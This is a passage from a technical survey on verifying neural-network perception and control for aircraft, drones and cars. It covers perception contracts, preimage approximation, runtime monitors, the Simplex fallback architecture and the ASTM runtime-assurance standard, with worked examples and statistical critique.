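DaRePC uses the data to set the size of the allowed set and then checks safety, whereas Hsieh and colleagues had set the size based on safety and then measured conformance.

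After 12 rounds, it found a contract with 92.4% conformance. Most of the environments it removed were very dim or very bright, but it also removed some with near-normal ambient light and sun angles of 0.25 to 0.4 radians (about 14 to 23 degrees). There, glare made the image too bright for the network to find the runway's points. In dimmer ambient light, the same sun angles helped the network because the sun made up for the missing light. An engineer who varied one factor at a time could easily miss this combination.

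Simulations support the division, since all 30 landings in the remaining environments were safe and 8 of the 10 in the removed ones were unsafe. When Li and colleagues widened the range of starting heights from 118–122 metres to 100–140 metres, the algorithm reported a counterexample, and all 30 simulations from it failed.

The second test used a drone with 12 state variables that flies through a series of gates, in a simulator built from photographs of the laboratory, with varying fog and light. The drone's perception was so sensitive that Li and colleagues aimed for only 70% conformance, which required 5,756 samples, and reached 72.4% after 23 rounds. All 20 simulated flights in the remaining environments were safe, and 19 of 20 in the removed environments were unsafe. The drone's estimate also depends on earlier images, although the definition assumes it depends only on the current state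 and environment. They dealt with this by sampling along the planned path.

In *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) extended the method from showing that a system stays inside a set to showing that it converges on a path. They required a Lyapunov function to decrease for every allowed estimate until the aircraft is within 3.6 metres of its reference path. They used simulator images as well as Google Earth images of Heathrow and O'Hare with varying light and snow, and found a suitable range of conditions for both airports.

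### From the estimate back to the true state

A perception contract gives the allowed estimates for a known true state, but during operation the system has only the estimate and must infer the state. An *inverse perception contract* gives, for each estimate, a set of states that should contain the true one.

In *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023) trained a network to output this set as an ellipsoid. Training penalises ellipsoids that miss the true value. It also penalises large ones, because otherwise the network could avoid misses by covering the whole room. They tested it on a real quadcopter that had to find a landing pad with its camera and switch off its motors inside a box 10 centimetres wide and 5 centimetres high. Most of the perception error arose because the camera and the system that tracks the quadcopter were not synchronised.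 On test data, the ellipsoid missed the pad's true position less than 0.2% of the time. The quadcopter landed safely with a controller that used the ellipsoid, but not with one that relied on the plain estimate.

In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra use inverse contracts to correct a car's perception while it drives. The controller acts as if the riskiest state in the contract's set of possible states were the true one. Suppose the distance to the car ahead is 30 metres according to the camera, and the set runs from 22 to 35 metres. The controller then brakes as it would at 22 metres. This is safe if the true distance is in the set, because the gap is then at least 22 metres.

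The safety theorem behind this method has two main conditions. The set must always contain the true state, and any action that is safe in a riskier state must also be safe in a less risky one. The second condition is natural for braking but not for steering. The paper's example measures risk by distance from the lane centre, so a car at the left edge and one at the right edge count as equally risky. Steering hard to the right keeps the first car on the road but sends the second off it. The condition can fail whenever the set includes states on both sides of the centre. For the experiments, the researchers chose the weights in their risk measure by trial and error.

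This correction made 33 of 45 unsafe simulated drives safe, and those 33 took only 2.8% longer on average than with perfect perception. The researchers trained the inverse contract on part of a set of 5,000 pairs of states and estimates, and it contained the true state in 91.2% of test cases. The steering controller, as well as the misses, seems to affect which drives fail. Of the three controllers tested, one failed in 9 of its 15 bad-weather drives, one in 3 and one in none, although all three used the same perception software and inverse contract.

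### Proved sufficiency, tested conformance

In all these studies, the guarantee for the real system depends on conformance, and the evidence for conformance comes from data. Astorga and colleagues state that conformance cannot be proved, because nobody has a formal description of which images belong to which true state. A proof becomes possible with a model of the images, such as the generator used for TaxiNet. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) models them with geometric transformations that a verifier can bound. Such a proof covers only the modelled images, and whether real images match them remains an open question.

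The theorem needs every estimate to conform, and 92.4% falls far short of that. The 30 simulated landings produced about 30,000 estimates, of which 29,590 conformed, so on average about 14 estimates per landing fell outside the contract. One landing left the set of states that the analysis had computed as reachable. All 30 were still safe, but the theorem does not explain why. Most likely, a few bad estimates among a thousand have little effect on an aircraft that moves slowly relative to its control rate.

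An engineer could ask for a contract that holds throughout a landing with 99% probability. If each landing involves 1,000 estimates and the engineer assumes nothing about how the misses are spread, each estimate must conform with at least 99.999% probability. To establish this with the same confidence as in the landing study, the engineer would need about 690,000 independent samples without a miss.

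Another weakness in the statistics is that DaRePC fits the contract to the same samples it uses to measure conformance, whereas Hoeffding's inequality assumes the contract is fixed before sampling. With 40,000 samples and a simple contract, the resulting error is probably small, and a separate test set would remove it. Sun and colleagues' bound accounts for this reuse of samples by adding a term proportional to √(p/N) for p network parameters and N samples. If the network has as many parameters as there are samples, the root equals 1, and the bound is useless unless the factor multiplying the root is small.

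Conformal prediction avoids the problem by setting aside data for calibration. An engineer can bound the next error with 99% probability by sorting 999 calibration errors and taking the 990th smallest. This works for any network and any distribution of errors. The engineer can also treat a whole landing as one sample by recording its largest error, so that correlation between frames doesn't invalidate the bound. A 99% bound then requires at least 99 landings. But the 99% is an average over all conditions, and the errors that exceed the bound may all occur in one condition, such as glare.

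All of these methods assume that new cases come from the same distribution as the sample. Suppose a contract holds for 99% of estimates in ordinary light and 60% in glare, and 2% of the test images have glare. The measured rate is then about 98%. At an airport where half the approaches have glare from a low winter sun, the true rate is below 80%. Collecting more images from the original distribution would only make the 98% estimate more precise.

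In Li and colleagues' results, the conformance rate depended heavily on how states were sampled. For the landing contract, it was 92.4% on the original samples and 98.6% on states from simulated landings. For the drone contract, the corresponding rates were 72.4% and 93.6%. The rate was higher in simulation both times, probably because a controlled aircraft spends most of its time near the planned path, but a new runway or a dirty lens could lower it. Peper and colleagues propose testing on new data before deployment, which can reveal such a change if the data include the conditions that cause it.

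Hsieh and colleagues warn against reading their score as a probability that the system is safe, because nobody knows how the test distribution relates to real driving. Li and colleagues write that their guarantees make sense only while the sampling distribution stays the same in deployment, and they call for ways to detect and adapt to changes. They justify the method by arguing that proofs about large perception networks will probably remain out of reach for some time, while industry is already putting such networks into vehicles. A contract at least gives testers a precise requirement to check and shows designers where perception is fragile.

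This is a good argument for using contracts in design, and the simulations support it, since 27 of the 30 run outside the approved environments ended in failure. The glare finding doesn't depend on the exact conformance rate either, because an engineer can check it by simulating an approach into a low sun. A certification authority that needs a failure rate for real landings would still have to get it from data representative of those landings.

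## Computing the input conditions under which a property holds

Li and colleagues' landing study used sampling to search for the lighting conditions under which a contract held. When a network's inputs are a few numbers with known ranges, the same kind of search can produce a proof. An engineer starts with a property of the output and computes a set of inputs for which the network provably satisfies it.

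A composed argument needs such a set because someone has to write down a contract's assumption before anyone can check it. For the car in the cross-wind, the assumption that both sensor readings lie within 3.25 came from algebra. Without such a derivation, an engineer has to guess a region and run a verifier on it. If the region is too large, the verifier returns a single counterexample, which is little help in finding where the property holds. If the region is too small, the proof succeeds, but the rest of the system may be unable to keep the inputs inside it.

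The *preimage* of a set of outputs is the set of all inputs that the network maps into it. It is the weakest assumption under which the network keeps its side of the contract. Exact preimages are usually too complicated to compute, so researchers approximate them from one side or the other:

- An *inner approximation* lies entirely within the preimage. Every input in it has the property, so it is safe to use as a contract's assumption.
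- An *outer approximation* contains the whole preimage. Inputs outside it certainly lack the property, but some inputs inside it may lack it too.

Outer approximations are most useful when the property in question is a failure, because every input outside one is then safe.

### A preimage worked by hand

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and two ReLU units:

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

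The desired property is y ≤ 1.5. Each unit is either on or off, which gives four cases:

| First unit | Second unit | Output y | Condition for y ≤ 1.5 | Area where it holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0 | none | 1 |
| on | off | x₁ + x₂ | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1.5 | 0.9375 |
| off | on | x₁ − x₂ | x₁ − x₂ ≤ 1.5 | 0.9375 |
| on | on | 2x₁ | x₁ ≤ 0.75 | 0.5625 |

The preimage is the union of these four pieces. Its area is 3.4375, or 86% of the square of possible inputs.

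Linear relaxation avoids the four cases by enclosing each ReLU between straight lines. Write z for a unit's input, which here lies between −2 and 2. Then

z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ z/2 + 1.

Adding the two upper limits gives y ≤ x₁ + 2, so the property certainly holds when x₁ ≤ −0.5. This inner approximation has an area of 1, or 29% of the preimage. Adding the two lower limits gives y ≥ 2x₁, so the property can hold only when x₁ ≤ 0.75. This outer approximation is only 2% larger than the preimage, but a contract that used it as the input condition would be false. For example, the property fails at x₁ = 0.7 and x₂ = 0.9, where y is 1.6.

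Splitting improves the inner approximation. If we cut the square along x₁ + x₂ = 0, where the first unit switches on, that unit is exactly linear in each half and only the second needs a relaxation. The condition becomes x₁ − x₂ ≤ 1 in the half where the first unit is off, and 3x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 in the other. The two pieces cover 73% of the preimage. Splitting on the second unit as well gives the exact preimage.

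With n units, the exact answer can require up to 2ⁿ pieces. Marzari, Bicego and colleagues note in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025) that the exact problem is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula.

### Balls around groups of labelled inputs

An early method took its candidate regions from data. Gopinath, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *DeepSafe*, assumed that if many known inputs lie close together and have the same correct label, every input among them should have that label too. Their method has four steps:

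1. Divide the labelled inputs into clusters of nearby points, starting with as many clusters as there are labels. If a cluster contains several labels, divide it again, and continue until every cluster has only one.
2. Draw a ball around the centre of each cluster. Its radius is the average distance of the cluster's points from the centre, because the edges of a cluster are more likely to contain inputs that deserve another label.
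3. Start with the densest clusters. For each wrong label, use a verifier to search the ball for an input where that label beats the correct one.
4. If no wrong label can win, the ball is fully safe. If the verifier rules out only some of them, the ball is safe against those labels.

They ran this on one of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, with about 2.7 million labelled inputs. Eighteen of the 40 densest clusters were fully safe. On a network that classifies handwritten digits, none of the ten densest clusters was fully safe.

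By 2018, Păsăreanu and colleagues had 177 proven regions for ACAS Xu, of which 125 were fully safe and 52 were safe against particular labels. In one of them, the network always advises "clear of conflict" when its five scaled inputs satisfy

|x₁ − 0.19| + |x₂ − 0.31| + |x₃ − 0.28| + |x₄ − 0.33| + |x₅ − 0.33| ≤ 0.28.

This is a ball in *Manhattan distance*, which adds up the differences in each input. One input can move by 0.28 only if the other four stay at the centre. If all five move equally, each can move by 0.056. If each scaled input has a range of about 1, the ball fills about 0.05% of the input space, and 177 balls of that size would fill only about 8% even if none overlapped.

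The distance measure also leaves part of each cluster outside the proofs. The 2017 study formed its ACAS Xu clusters using Euclidean distance, but the verifier Reluplex couldn't handle that measure, so the proofs used Manhattan distance with the same radius. In five dimensions, the Manhattan ball has about 5% of the volume of the Euclidean one.

A proof for a ball shows that the network gives every input in the ball the same label. Whether that label is correct still depends on the assumption about clusters. Gopinath and colleagues acknowledge that if the data is unrepresentative, the network's label can match the cluster's and still be wrong for part of the ball.

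### Conditions from neuron activations

In *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019) build conditions that specify which ReLU units are on and which are off. Unlike balls, these conditions take into account how the network computes its answer. In the hand-worked network, the condition "both units off" guarantees y ≤ 1.5. Requiring only one unit to be off does not guarantee this, since the other can still reach 2.

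If a pattern fixes the on/off state of a unit and of every unit that feeds into it, that unit's input is a linear function of the network's inputs. Requiring the unit to be on or off is therefore a linear inequality, and the whole pattern describes a convex region with flat sides. To find a pattern, the method runs the network on one input that has the desired property and records the state of every unit. It then drops requirements, starting with the last layer, as long as a verifier can still prove the property.

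Regions found this way tend to be tiny, because few inputs switch all the same units on and off. A *layer pattern* is broader. It fixes units in only one layer, so it can group inputs that activate different units in earlier layers. The method learns layer patterns from data with decision trees, then passes the promising ones to a verifier.

For one ACAS Xu network, the fifth-layer pattern for "clear of conflict" that matched the most sample inputs matched 109,417 of 384,221. The verifier rejected it at first. The version that passed fixes 48 of the layer's 50 units, so it may match far fewer inputs. The researchers also proved the property for 3,600 convex input regions, taking about a minute for each, but these regions covered only 5,532 of the samples, or about 1.5 per region.

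A proven layer pattern can act as a contract inside the network. One proof shows that every input in the region of interest produces the pattern, and another shows that the pattern guarantees the output. For one property, splitting the proof this way reduced the time from 31 minutes to 7. For another property, a direct proof timed out after 12 hours, while the longest of the parallel jobs that replaced it took 2 hours and 10 minutes.

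To make the regions readable, Gopinath and colleagues fitted boxes inside them. One box guarantees "clear of conflict" when the intruder is 31,900 to 37,976 feet away, its direction is between 1.684 and 2.5133 radians, its relative heading is −2.83 radians, the ownship's speed is between 414.3 and 506.86 feet per second, and the intruder's speed is 300 feet per second. Experts on the system confirmed that the properties found this way were valid and new. This box is nearly useless as a contract, though, because it requires exact values for two inputs, and a real intruder almost never flies at exactly 300 feet per second. It would be more useful in software that rounds its inputs to a grid containing those values.

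*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) turned the approach into a general tool that can also use the units' numerical values, which allows finer conditions than whether each unit is on or off.

### Bounding preimages of larger networks

*Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix and colleagues, 2023) presents INVPROP, an algorithm that computes outer approximations of preimages. It picks a direction in the input space and bounds how far the preimage can extend that way. Repeating this for many directions encloses the preimage in a convex shape.

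Ordinary relaxation limits each unit's value using only the range of the inputs. INVPROP also uses the required output. In the hand-worked network, neither ReLU can be negative, so if y is at most 1.5, each ReLU is at most 1.5. This adds x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1.5 and x₁ − x₂ ≤ 1.5, which together with x₁ ≤ 0.75 describe the preimage exactly. In a deeper network, a tighter limit on one layer can tighten the limits on layers before and after it, so the algorithm passes over the layers repeatedly.

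In one test, Kotha and colleagues used INVPROP to estimate which states of a simple two-variable control system lead to an obstacle ten steps later. The resulting set was 1.46 times as large as the true one and took 18 seconds to compute. An earlier method took 43 seconds and produced a set about 4,000 times too large. They also used INVPROP with a 167,000-neuron object detector, but only to speed up yes-or-no queries, not to describe the preimage. On 116 difficult queries, it raised the number of proofs from 48 to 54.

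A single convex shape fits some preimages badly. For a classifier that flags unfamiliar inputs, the shape was 4.39 times as large as the preimage. Dividing the input space into four parts and bounding the preimage separately in each reduced the ratio to 1.14.

*PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) builds its method around such splitting and computes both inner and outer approximations. The result is a set of non-overlapping *polytopes*, flat-sided shapes like those in the hand-worked example. At each step, the program uses random samples to estimate where the gap between the approximation and the preimage is largest. It splits that part on an input or a ReLU unit and bounds both halves again. A user can stop it at any time and keep a valid answer. The table shows its inner approximations. The coverage target was 90% of the preimage in the first two rows and 75% in the others.

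| Network | Polytopes | Share of preimage covered | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking, 2 layers of 10 units | 4 | 94.5% | 1.1 s |
| VerticalCAS, average of nine networks | 15 | 90.8% | 10.8 s |
| Pole balancing, 2 layers of 64 | 66 | 75.5% | 31 s |
| Aircraft formation control, 2 layers of 256 | 677 | 75.0% | 590 s |
| Digits, 6 layers of 100, every pixel changed by up to 0.09 | 563 | 75.1% | 366 s |
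| Digits, same network, any change to a central 4-by-4 patch | 678 | 42.7% | 514 s |

An exact method took 53 minutes on average for the parking network and 106 minutes for VerticalCAS, and it couldn't handle the larger controllers. The preimages it computed had an average of 13 polytopes for the parking network and 131 for VerticalCAS, far fewer than the roughly one million on-off patterns that 20 units allow, so the worst case can greatly overstate how complicated a preimage is.

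The polytopes are proven, but the shares in the table are estimates from random samples. In *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*, Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025) add confidence intervals to these estimates. With 2,000 samples, the intervals were less than one percentage point wide for most tasks. Their version, PREMAP2, is at least ten times faster on control tasks and also handles convolutional networks, the standard type for images.

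Two newer methods rely on learning. Marzari and colleagues use random decision trees to propose regions and give statistical guarantees, so a region may contain a few inputs that lack the property. *Representation Learning for Exact Preimages* (2026) replaces the network f with a learned function F whose preimages are easier to find. If F always stays within ε of f, then every input with F(x) ≤ g − ε also has f(x) ≤ g. These inputs form an inner approximation of the preimage, and the inputs with F(x) ≤ g + ε form an outer one. Both approximations require a proven value of ε.

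### Removing variables that nobody controls

Sometimes the rest of the system can limit one input but guarantees nothing about another. Suppose it can control x₁ in the hand-worked network, while x₂ could be anything from −1 to 1. We then need a condition on x₁ alone that ensures y ≤ 1.5 for every x₂ in that range. The worst case is x₂ = 1 or −1, where y = x₁ + 1, so the condition is x₁ ≤ 0.5.

*Quantifier elimination* does this mechanically. It takes a formula containing "for every x₂" or "there is an x₂" and returns an equivalent formula without x₂. Ren, Chandrasekar and Murugesan (2019) had earlier used it to combine contracts in *Using Quantifier Elimination to Enhance the Safety Assurance of Deep Neural Networks*. Joining all the components' contracts and eliminating the signals that pass between components leaves the strongest property those contracts imply for the whole system.

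For an ACAS Xu network, a solver computed how far the inputs can move from a sample point before one output changes by more than a chosen amount. Within 0.01 of the point, the output changed by at most 0.00000651. To keep the change below 0.000003, the inputs must stay within 0.0046009 of the point. The solver found this limit in 4.5 seconds, after a first analysis of the region that took 75 seconds. Scaling the first result proportionally gives almost the same limit, 0.0046, because the network is nearly linear in such a small region, but unlike the solver's result, this estimate is not a proof.

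The method soon becomes impractical as the number of units that might be either on or off grows. Ren and colleagues found that the solver could handle six to eight such units, usually within tens of seconds, but one more could push the time past 1,000 seconds.

### Conditions that the rest of the system can establish

A proven condition helps an argument about the whole system only if the rest of the system ensures that the condition holds. For a network with a few physical inputs, an engineer can at least try to prove that it does. In the readable ACAS Xu box, the distance between the aircraft can change by up to about 800 feet per second, so they may leave the box's 6,000-foot range of distances within eight seconds. The argument then needs another proven condition for the states they enter, and another after that. Separate balls or boxes rarely provide this sequence of conditions.

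Conditions on pixels or internal units are harder to use. No fact about a taxiway or a camera implies that 48 particular units in the fifth layer will be on or off. The software can check such a condition after running the network, so it suits a runtime monitor, but a designer can't establish it in advance. Ball conditions have a milder version of this problem, because they add feet, radians and feet per second after scaling, and no aircraft requirement takes that form.

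Volume is also a misleading measure of usefulness when there are many inputs. For a handwritten digit with 784 pixels, shortening every side of the box by 1% leaves only 0.04% of its volume, although the permitted range of each pixel has hardly changed. Real images aren't spread evenly through the box either. Björklund and colleagues let users give some inputs more weight than others, which makes the coverage figure more meaningful if the weights reflect operating conditions.

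Engineers can avoid much of this difficulty by taking the region from the system proof, as in the cross-wind and VerSAILLE examples, and computing a preimage only when the certificate fails. In Zhang and colleagues' example of a pole-balancing controller, the verifier α,β-CROWN showed that the property did not hold throughout the requested region. PREMAP then computed two polytopes that cover 94.9% of the inputs for which the property holds. An engineer could use the network only within those polytopes and a simpler controller elsewhere.

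The other option is to retrain. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) applies this to networks that, like barrier functions, mark out safe states. During training, it computes approximate preimages of the violations so that it can correct whole regions instead of one counterexample at a time.

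## Runtime checks that inputs stay inside verified regions

When the system proof can't establish in advance that inputs will meet a computed condition, software can check each input as it arrives. This check is called a *runtime monitor*. When it raises an alarm, a *fallback* (a simpler, trusted controller or table) has to take over.

### A proof about the last layers

In 2019, Cheng, Huang and colleagues tried this on a network that Audi had developed for automated driving (*Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*). The network uses a camera image to compute the next point the car should drive to and the direction it should face. They wanted to prove that it never steers far to the left when the road bends to the right. As with the red lights, nobody can define "the road bends to the right" in terms of pixels. Letting the pixels take any value doesn't work either,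 because the verifier then always finds counterexamples that no camera would record, such as images without texture.

Their method avoids the pixels and most of the network:

1. Choose a layer near the output, and write v for the values it computes from an image.
2. Train a small second network, h, to tell from v whether the road bends to the right.
3. Run the driving network on its training images, which came from a stretch of the German A9 motorway. Record the smallest and largest value of each unit in the chosen layer. These limits define a region S.
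4. Use a mixed-integer solver to search S for values at which h reports a right bend and the remaining layers steer far left.
5. If there are none, deploy the network with a monitor that raises an alarm whenever v is outside S.

The solver's result holds for every v in S, so it applies whenever the monitor confirms that the current v is in S. Nobody has to verify the earlier layers, because the monitor checks the values they computed. S also doesn't have to contain the values from every image the car will record, because the monitor raises an alarm when v is outside S.

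The limits on single units were often too loose, so Cheng and colleagues also recorded limits on the difference between neighbouring units. Suppose the output is 3(v₁ − v₂), and both units ranged from 0 to 1 in training but never differed by more than 0.1. The limits on single units allow outputs up to 3, and adding the limit on their difference reduces this maximum to 0.3.

They proved the far-left property but couldn't prove that the network never steers straight ahead in a right bend. They suspect the problem lies in the network itself. For some other conditions, such as traffic in the next lane, h did little better than chance, probably because the late layers had discarded information that doesn't affect the output.

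Even when an image passes the monitor, the proof applies only if h recognises the bend. Cheng and colleagues write γ for the probability that an image shows a right bend that h misses, and give the guarantee a probability of 1 − γ. This can be misleading when right bends are rare. If 5% of images show a right bend and h misses a fifth of them, the guarantee has a probability of 99% but doesn't cover 20% of the right bends. Passing the monitor also doesn't show that an image resembles the training images, because a very different scene can produce values inside S. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) are more pessimistic. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, they argue that existing work can't achieve provable guarantees for such systems, and propose statistical ones.

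### Proved regions, stored patterns and boxes

Comparing a network's runtime values with its training values is part of a proof if someone has verified that the rest of the network satisfies a property over the whole region the monitor accepts. The monitor then catches every violation of that property, although it may also reject inputs that the network would have handled correctly. Without that verification, the comparison is just a warning sign. Passing it shows only that an input resembles the training data, so someone has to measure how often the network is wrong on inputs that pass.

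For networks with few inputs, checking whether an input is in a certified region takes a few comparisons. The cross-wind car's monitor would test whether both readings are within 3.25, and the lookup in a safety net is a similar check. The false-alarm rate depends on how much the certified regions leave out. A monitor using the two polytopes for pole balancing would reject about 5% of the good inputs by volume, and one using the 177 balls for ACAS Xu would reject most of the input space. The regions certified for Boeing's image classifier are so small that a monitor would reject almost every new image.

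Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, use a check that works for larger networks but has no certificate behind it. For each class, they run the network on the training images that it classifies correctly and store which ReLU units in a late layer are on. They then add all patterns that differ from a stored one in at most a chosen number of units. In operation, the monitor raises an alarm if the current pattern isn't stored for the class that the network picked. Their results for a network that misreads 1.19% of handwritten digits imply these rates:

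| Units that may differ | Errors that raise an alarm | Correct answers that raise an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69% | 6.9% |
| 1 | 37% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 16% | 0.4% |

They point out that every alarm is genuine, because the pattern is missing from the stored set. But a missing pattern doesn't guarantee that the network's answer is wrong. In the first row, the network had read the digit correctly in 89% of the alarms.

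Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, store ranges of values instead. For each class, they group the values from correctly classified training inputs into clusters and draw the smallest box around each cluster. The monitor accepts an answer if the current values fall in one of that class's boxes. Several small boxes work better than one large box because the large box would include the empty space between clusters. The check takes less than a millisecond per input. Boxes in four layers caught more unfamiliar inputs than a more precise shape in one layer, with fewer false alarms, and took 2 seconds instead of 121.

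Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that values inside a box can come from the wrong class. Enlarging the boxes reduces false alarms but lets more unfamiliar inputs through. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) tolerates bounded deviations from the training values. This tolerance limits false alarms but doesn't show that the monitor catches errors.

### Scores for unfamiliar inputs

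An *out-of-distribution score* measures how unusual an input is compared with the training data. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, compared three monitors for a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The first uses other sensors to check that the aircraft's position and attitude are inside the operating domain. The second rejects images whose brightness, saturation, entropy or amount of edges is extreme compared with the training images. The third uses boxes around internal values. On 2,212 synthetic images of 79 new runways, the network made an error on 20.2%, judged by a strict standard for locating the runway. Their results correspond to these rates:

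| Monitor | Errors rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Operating domain | 23% | 20% |
| Image statistics | 20% | 19% |
| Boxes on internal values | 20% | 8% |
| All three | 48% | 39% |

A monitor that rejected 19% of images at random would also catch about 19% of the errors, so the image statistics are almost useless for detecting errors here. Together, the monitors reject 41% of images, but the error rate among the accepted ones falls only to 17.7%. Some of these rejections are intended, because the first monitor should reject images taken from outside the permitted approach cone even if the network finds the runway. Dario and colleagues still conclude that availability is too low for safety-critical use.

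The image statistics do better on some damaged images. On strongly blurred ones, they reject every image and so catch every error, which may be the right response to a faulty lens. But at a medium level of frosted blur, where the network is wrong on 39% of images, they reject only 16% of the errors, while rejecting 22% of the correct answers.

Using several frames helps a little. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) monitors a lidar detector for missed road users. When it catches half of the frames with a missed object, it raises false alarms on 24% of the other frames. When it catches 95%, it raises them on 76%, which at the dataset's two frames per second is more than one false alarm per second. The detector's own confidence did worse than chance at identifying frames with missed objects, probably because those frames also tend to contain more objects that it detects confidently.

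A rule about a specific failure can work much better. The monitor in *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) raises an alarm when, for example, a nearby pedestrian disappears from the detector's output without leaving the area. It caught 29 of 31 failures and raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary observations, so the true false-alarm rate is below 3.6% with 95% confidence. In the two failures it missed, the detector had relabelled the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, which the rules didn't cover.

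Thresholds also need updating as conditions change. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026), which monitors robot tasks, updates its threshold only after successful attempts. It raises false alarms on 8% to 9% of successful attempts, but on 19% to 37% when several changes compound. In a test that also updated the threshold after failures, it flagged 29% of failures instead of 94%, presumably because the threshold had adjusted to them.

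### Proofs computed during operation

A system can also try to prove a property for each new input and refuse to use the network's answer if it finds no proof. The input and output are already available during operation, so a proof is useful only for what is still unknown, such as the true value behind a noisy sensor reading. If the sensor error is at most 0.25, a verifier can check whether the network gives the same advice for every value within 0.25 of the reading. If it does, noise can't have changed the advice.

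A timeout counts as a refusal, so the false-alarm rate depends on how much computing time is available. Boeing's small landing network needs little computing time, but many queries on its image classifier would time out. Even a successful proof doesn't show that the answer is right, as with the verification filter for taxiing.

The other unknown is where the vehicle will go next. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) describes a system that computes the set of states a car can reach and switches to a safety controller if that set overlaps an obstacle. The network can be any size because the analysis uses only the network's effect on the car. *Neural Network Verification in Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems (CPS)* (Johnson, 2024) describes methods of this kind that guarantee an answer by a deadline, and gives the example of an underwater vehicle that loses a thruster.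 *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) mentions systems that verify whole command sequences during operation and use a stored safe sequence if time runs out.

### Whether the fallback still has time

An alarm helps only if the fallback can still keep the system safe when it takes over. The *switching condition* requires that the fallback can do so from every state the system can reach during the delay in detection and handover. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common way to meet this condition. Engineers compute the set of states from which the fallback can keep the system safe, then shrink this set by the furthest the system can move in one time step.

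Suppose a car drives at v = 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle, and the fallback brakes at b = 5 m/s². The monitor checks every 0.1 seconds and needs another 0.1 seconds to compute its result, and the brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond. The delay D is therefore up to 0.5 seconds. In that time, the network may accelerate the car at up to a = 2 m/s². The gap p must satisfy

p > vD + aD²/2 + (v + aD)²/(2b).

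This is the braking condition for the following car, with the delay replacing the controller's time step. The car travels 10.25 metres during the delay and reaches 21 m/s, then needs another 44.1 metres to stop.

| Delay (s) | Braking (m/s²) | Distance during delay (m) | Braking distance (m) | Gap needed (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10.3 | 44.1 | 54.4 |
| 0.7 | 5 | 14.5 | 45.8 | 60.3 |
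| 0.5 | 2.5 | 10.3 | 88.2 | 98.5 |

In the third row, the monitor waits for three consecutive bad images before raising an alarm. This removes isolated false alarms but adds 0.2 seconds to the delay and about 6 metres to the gap. In the last row, a wet road halves the braking. On a dry road, if the problem begins 45 metres from the obstacle, a car that brakes immediately stops with 5 metres to spare. With the half-second delay, it can hit the obstacle at almost 10 m/s.

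The car has to keep this gap at all times, because it can't use the camera to measure the distance once the monitor has rejected the camera's output. If the monitor never detects an error, the delay has no limit, so no gap is large enough.

### The Simplex architecture

The *Simplex architecture* combines an unverified, high-performance controller with a verified fallback and a *decision module*, which switches to the fallback before the system reaches a state that the fallback can't handle. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the name to a 1998 paper by Seto and colleagues. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* compares the design to a driving instructor's car, which has a second steering wheel and a second set of brakes.

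Formulas from ModelPlex can serve as the decision module's rule, because they check each action against a proved envelope. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) extends the design to several components and derives each component's switching rule from the assumptions in its contract. In both cases, safety doesn't depend on what the unverified controller does. A certificate for the controller can still be useful, because a better controller needs the fallback less often. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes, however, that the guarantee holds only if the fallback and the decision module execute correctly.

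The US Air Force's F-16 fighters carry a system of this kind in which the unverified controller is the pilot. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe how a student pilot lost consciousness in May 2016 during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The ground-collision system then levelled the wings and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system needed data on the aircraft's motion and the height of the terrain, but no model of the pilot.

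This is harder when the network is used for perception rather than control. The decision module takes the system's state as input, and if that state comes from the camera network, a wrong estimate affects both the decision module and the controller. Engineers then need either a second source for the state or a monitor on the network's inputs or internal values, which is subject to the error rates described above.

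### Aviation's runtime-assurance standard

Aviation engineers call this approach *runtime assurance*. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) sets out how to use it, mainly for unmanned aircraft. It allows an aircraft to contain a "complex function", such as a neural network, that hasn't gone through the usual assurance process, if trusted components surround it: an input manager that checks incoming data, a safety monitor, a switch and at least one recovery function. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that the trusted components need the same level of assurance that the complex function otherwise would.

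The standard defines coverage as an intersection. Let D_M be the operating points where designers have assured that a monitor detects misbehaviour, and D_R the points where they have assured that a recovery function keeps the aircraft safe. The system may operate only in

D_M ∩ D_R.

Designers must also account for every delay from sensor input to the end of recovery. ASTM recommends setting an acceptable false-alarm rate and preventing *chattering*, or frequent switching between the network and the fallback. It also advises against using runtime assurance to make up for a poorly designed function.

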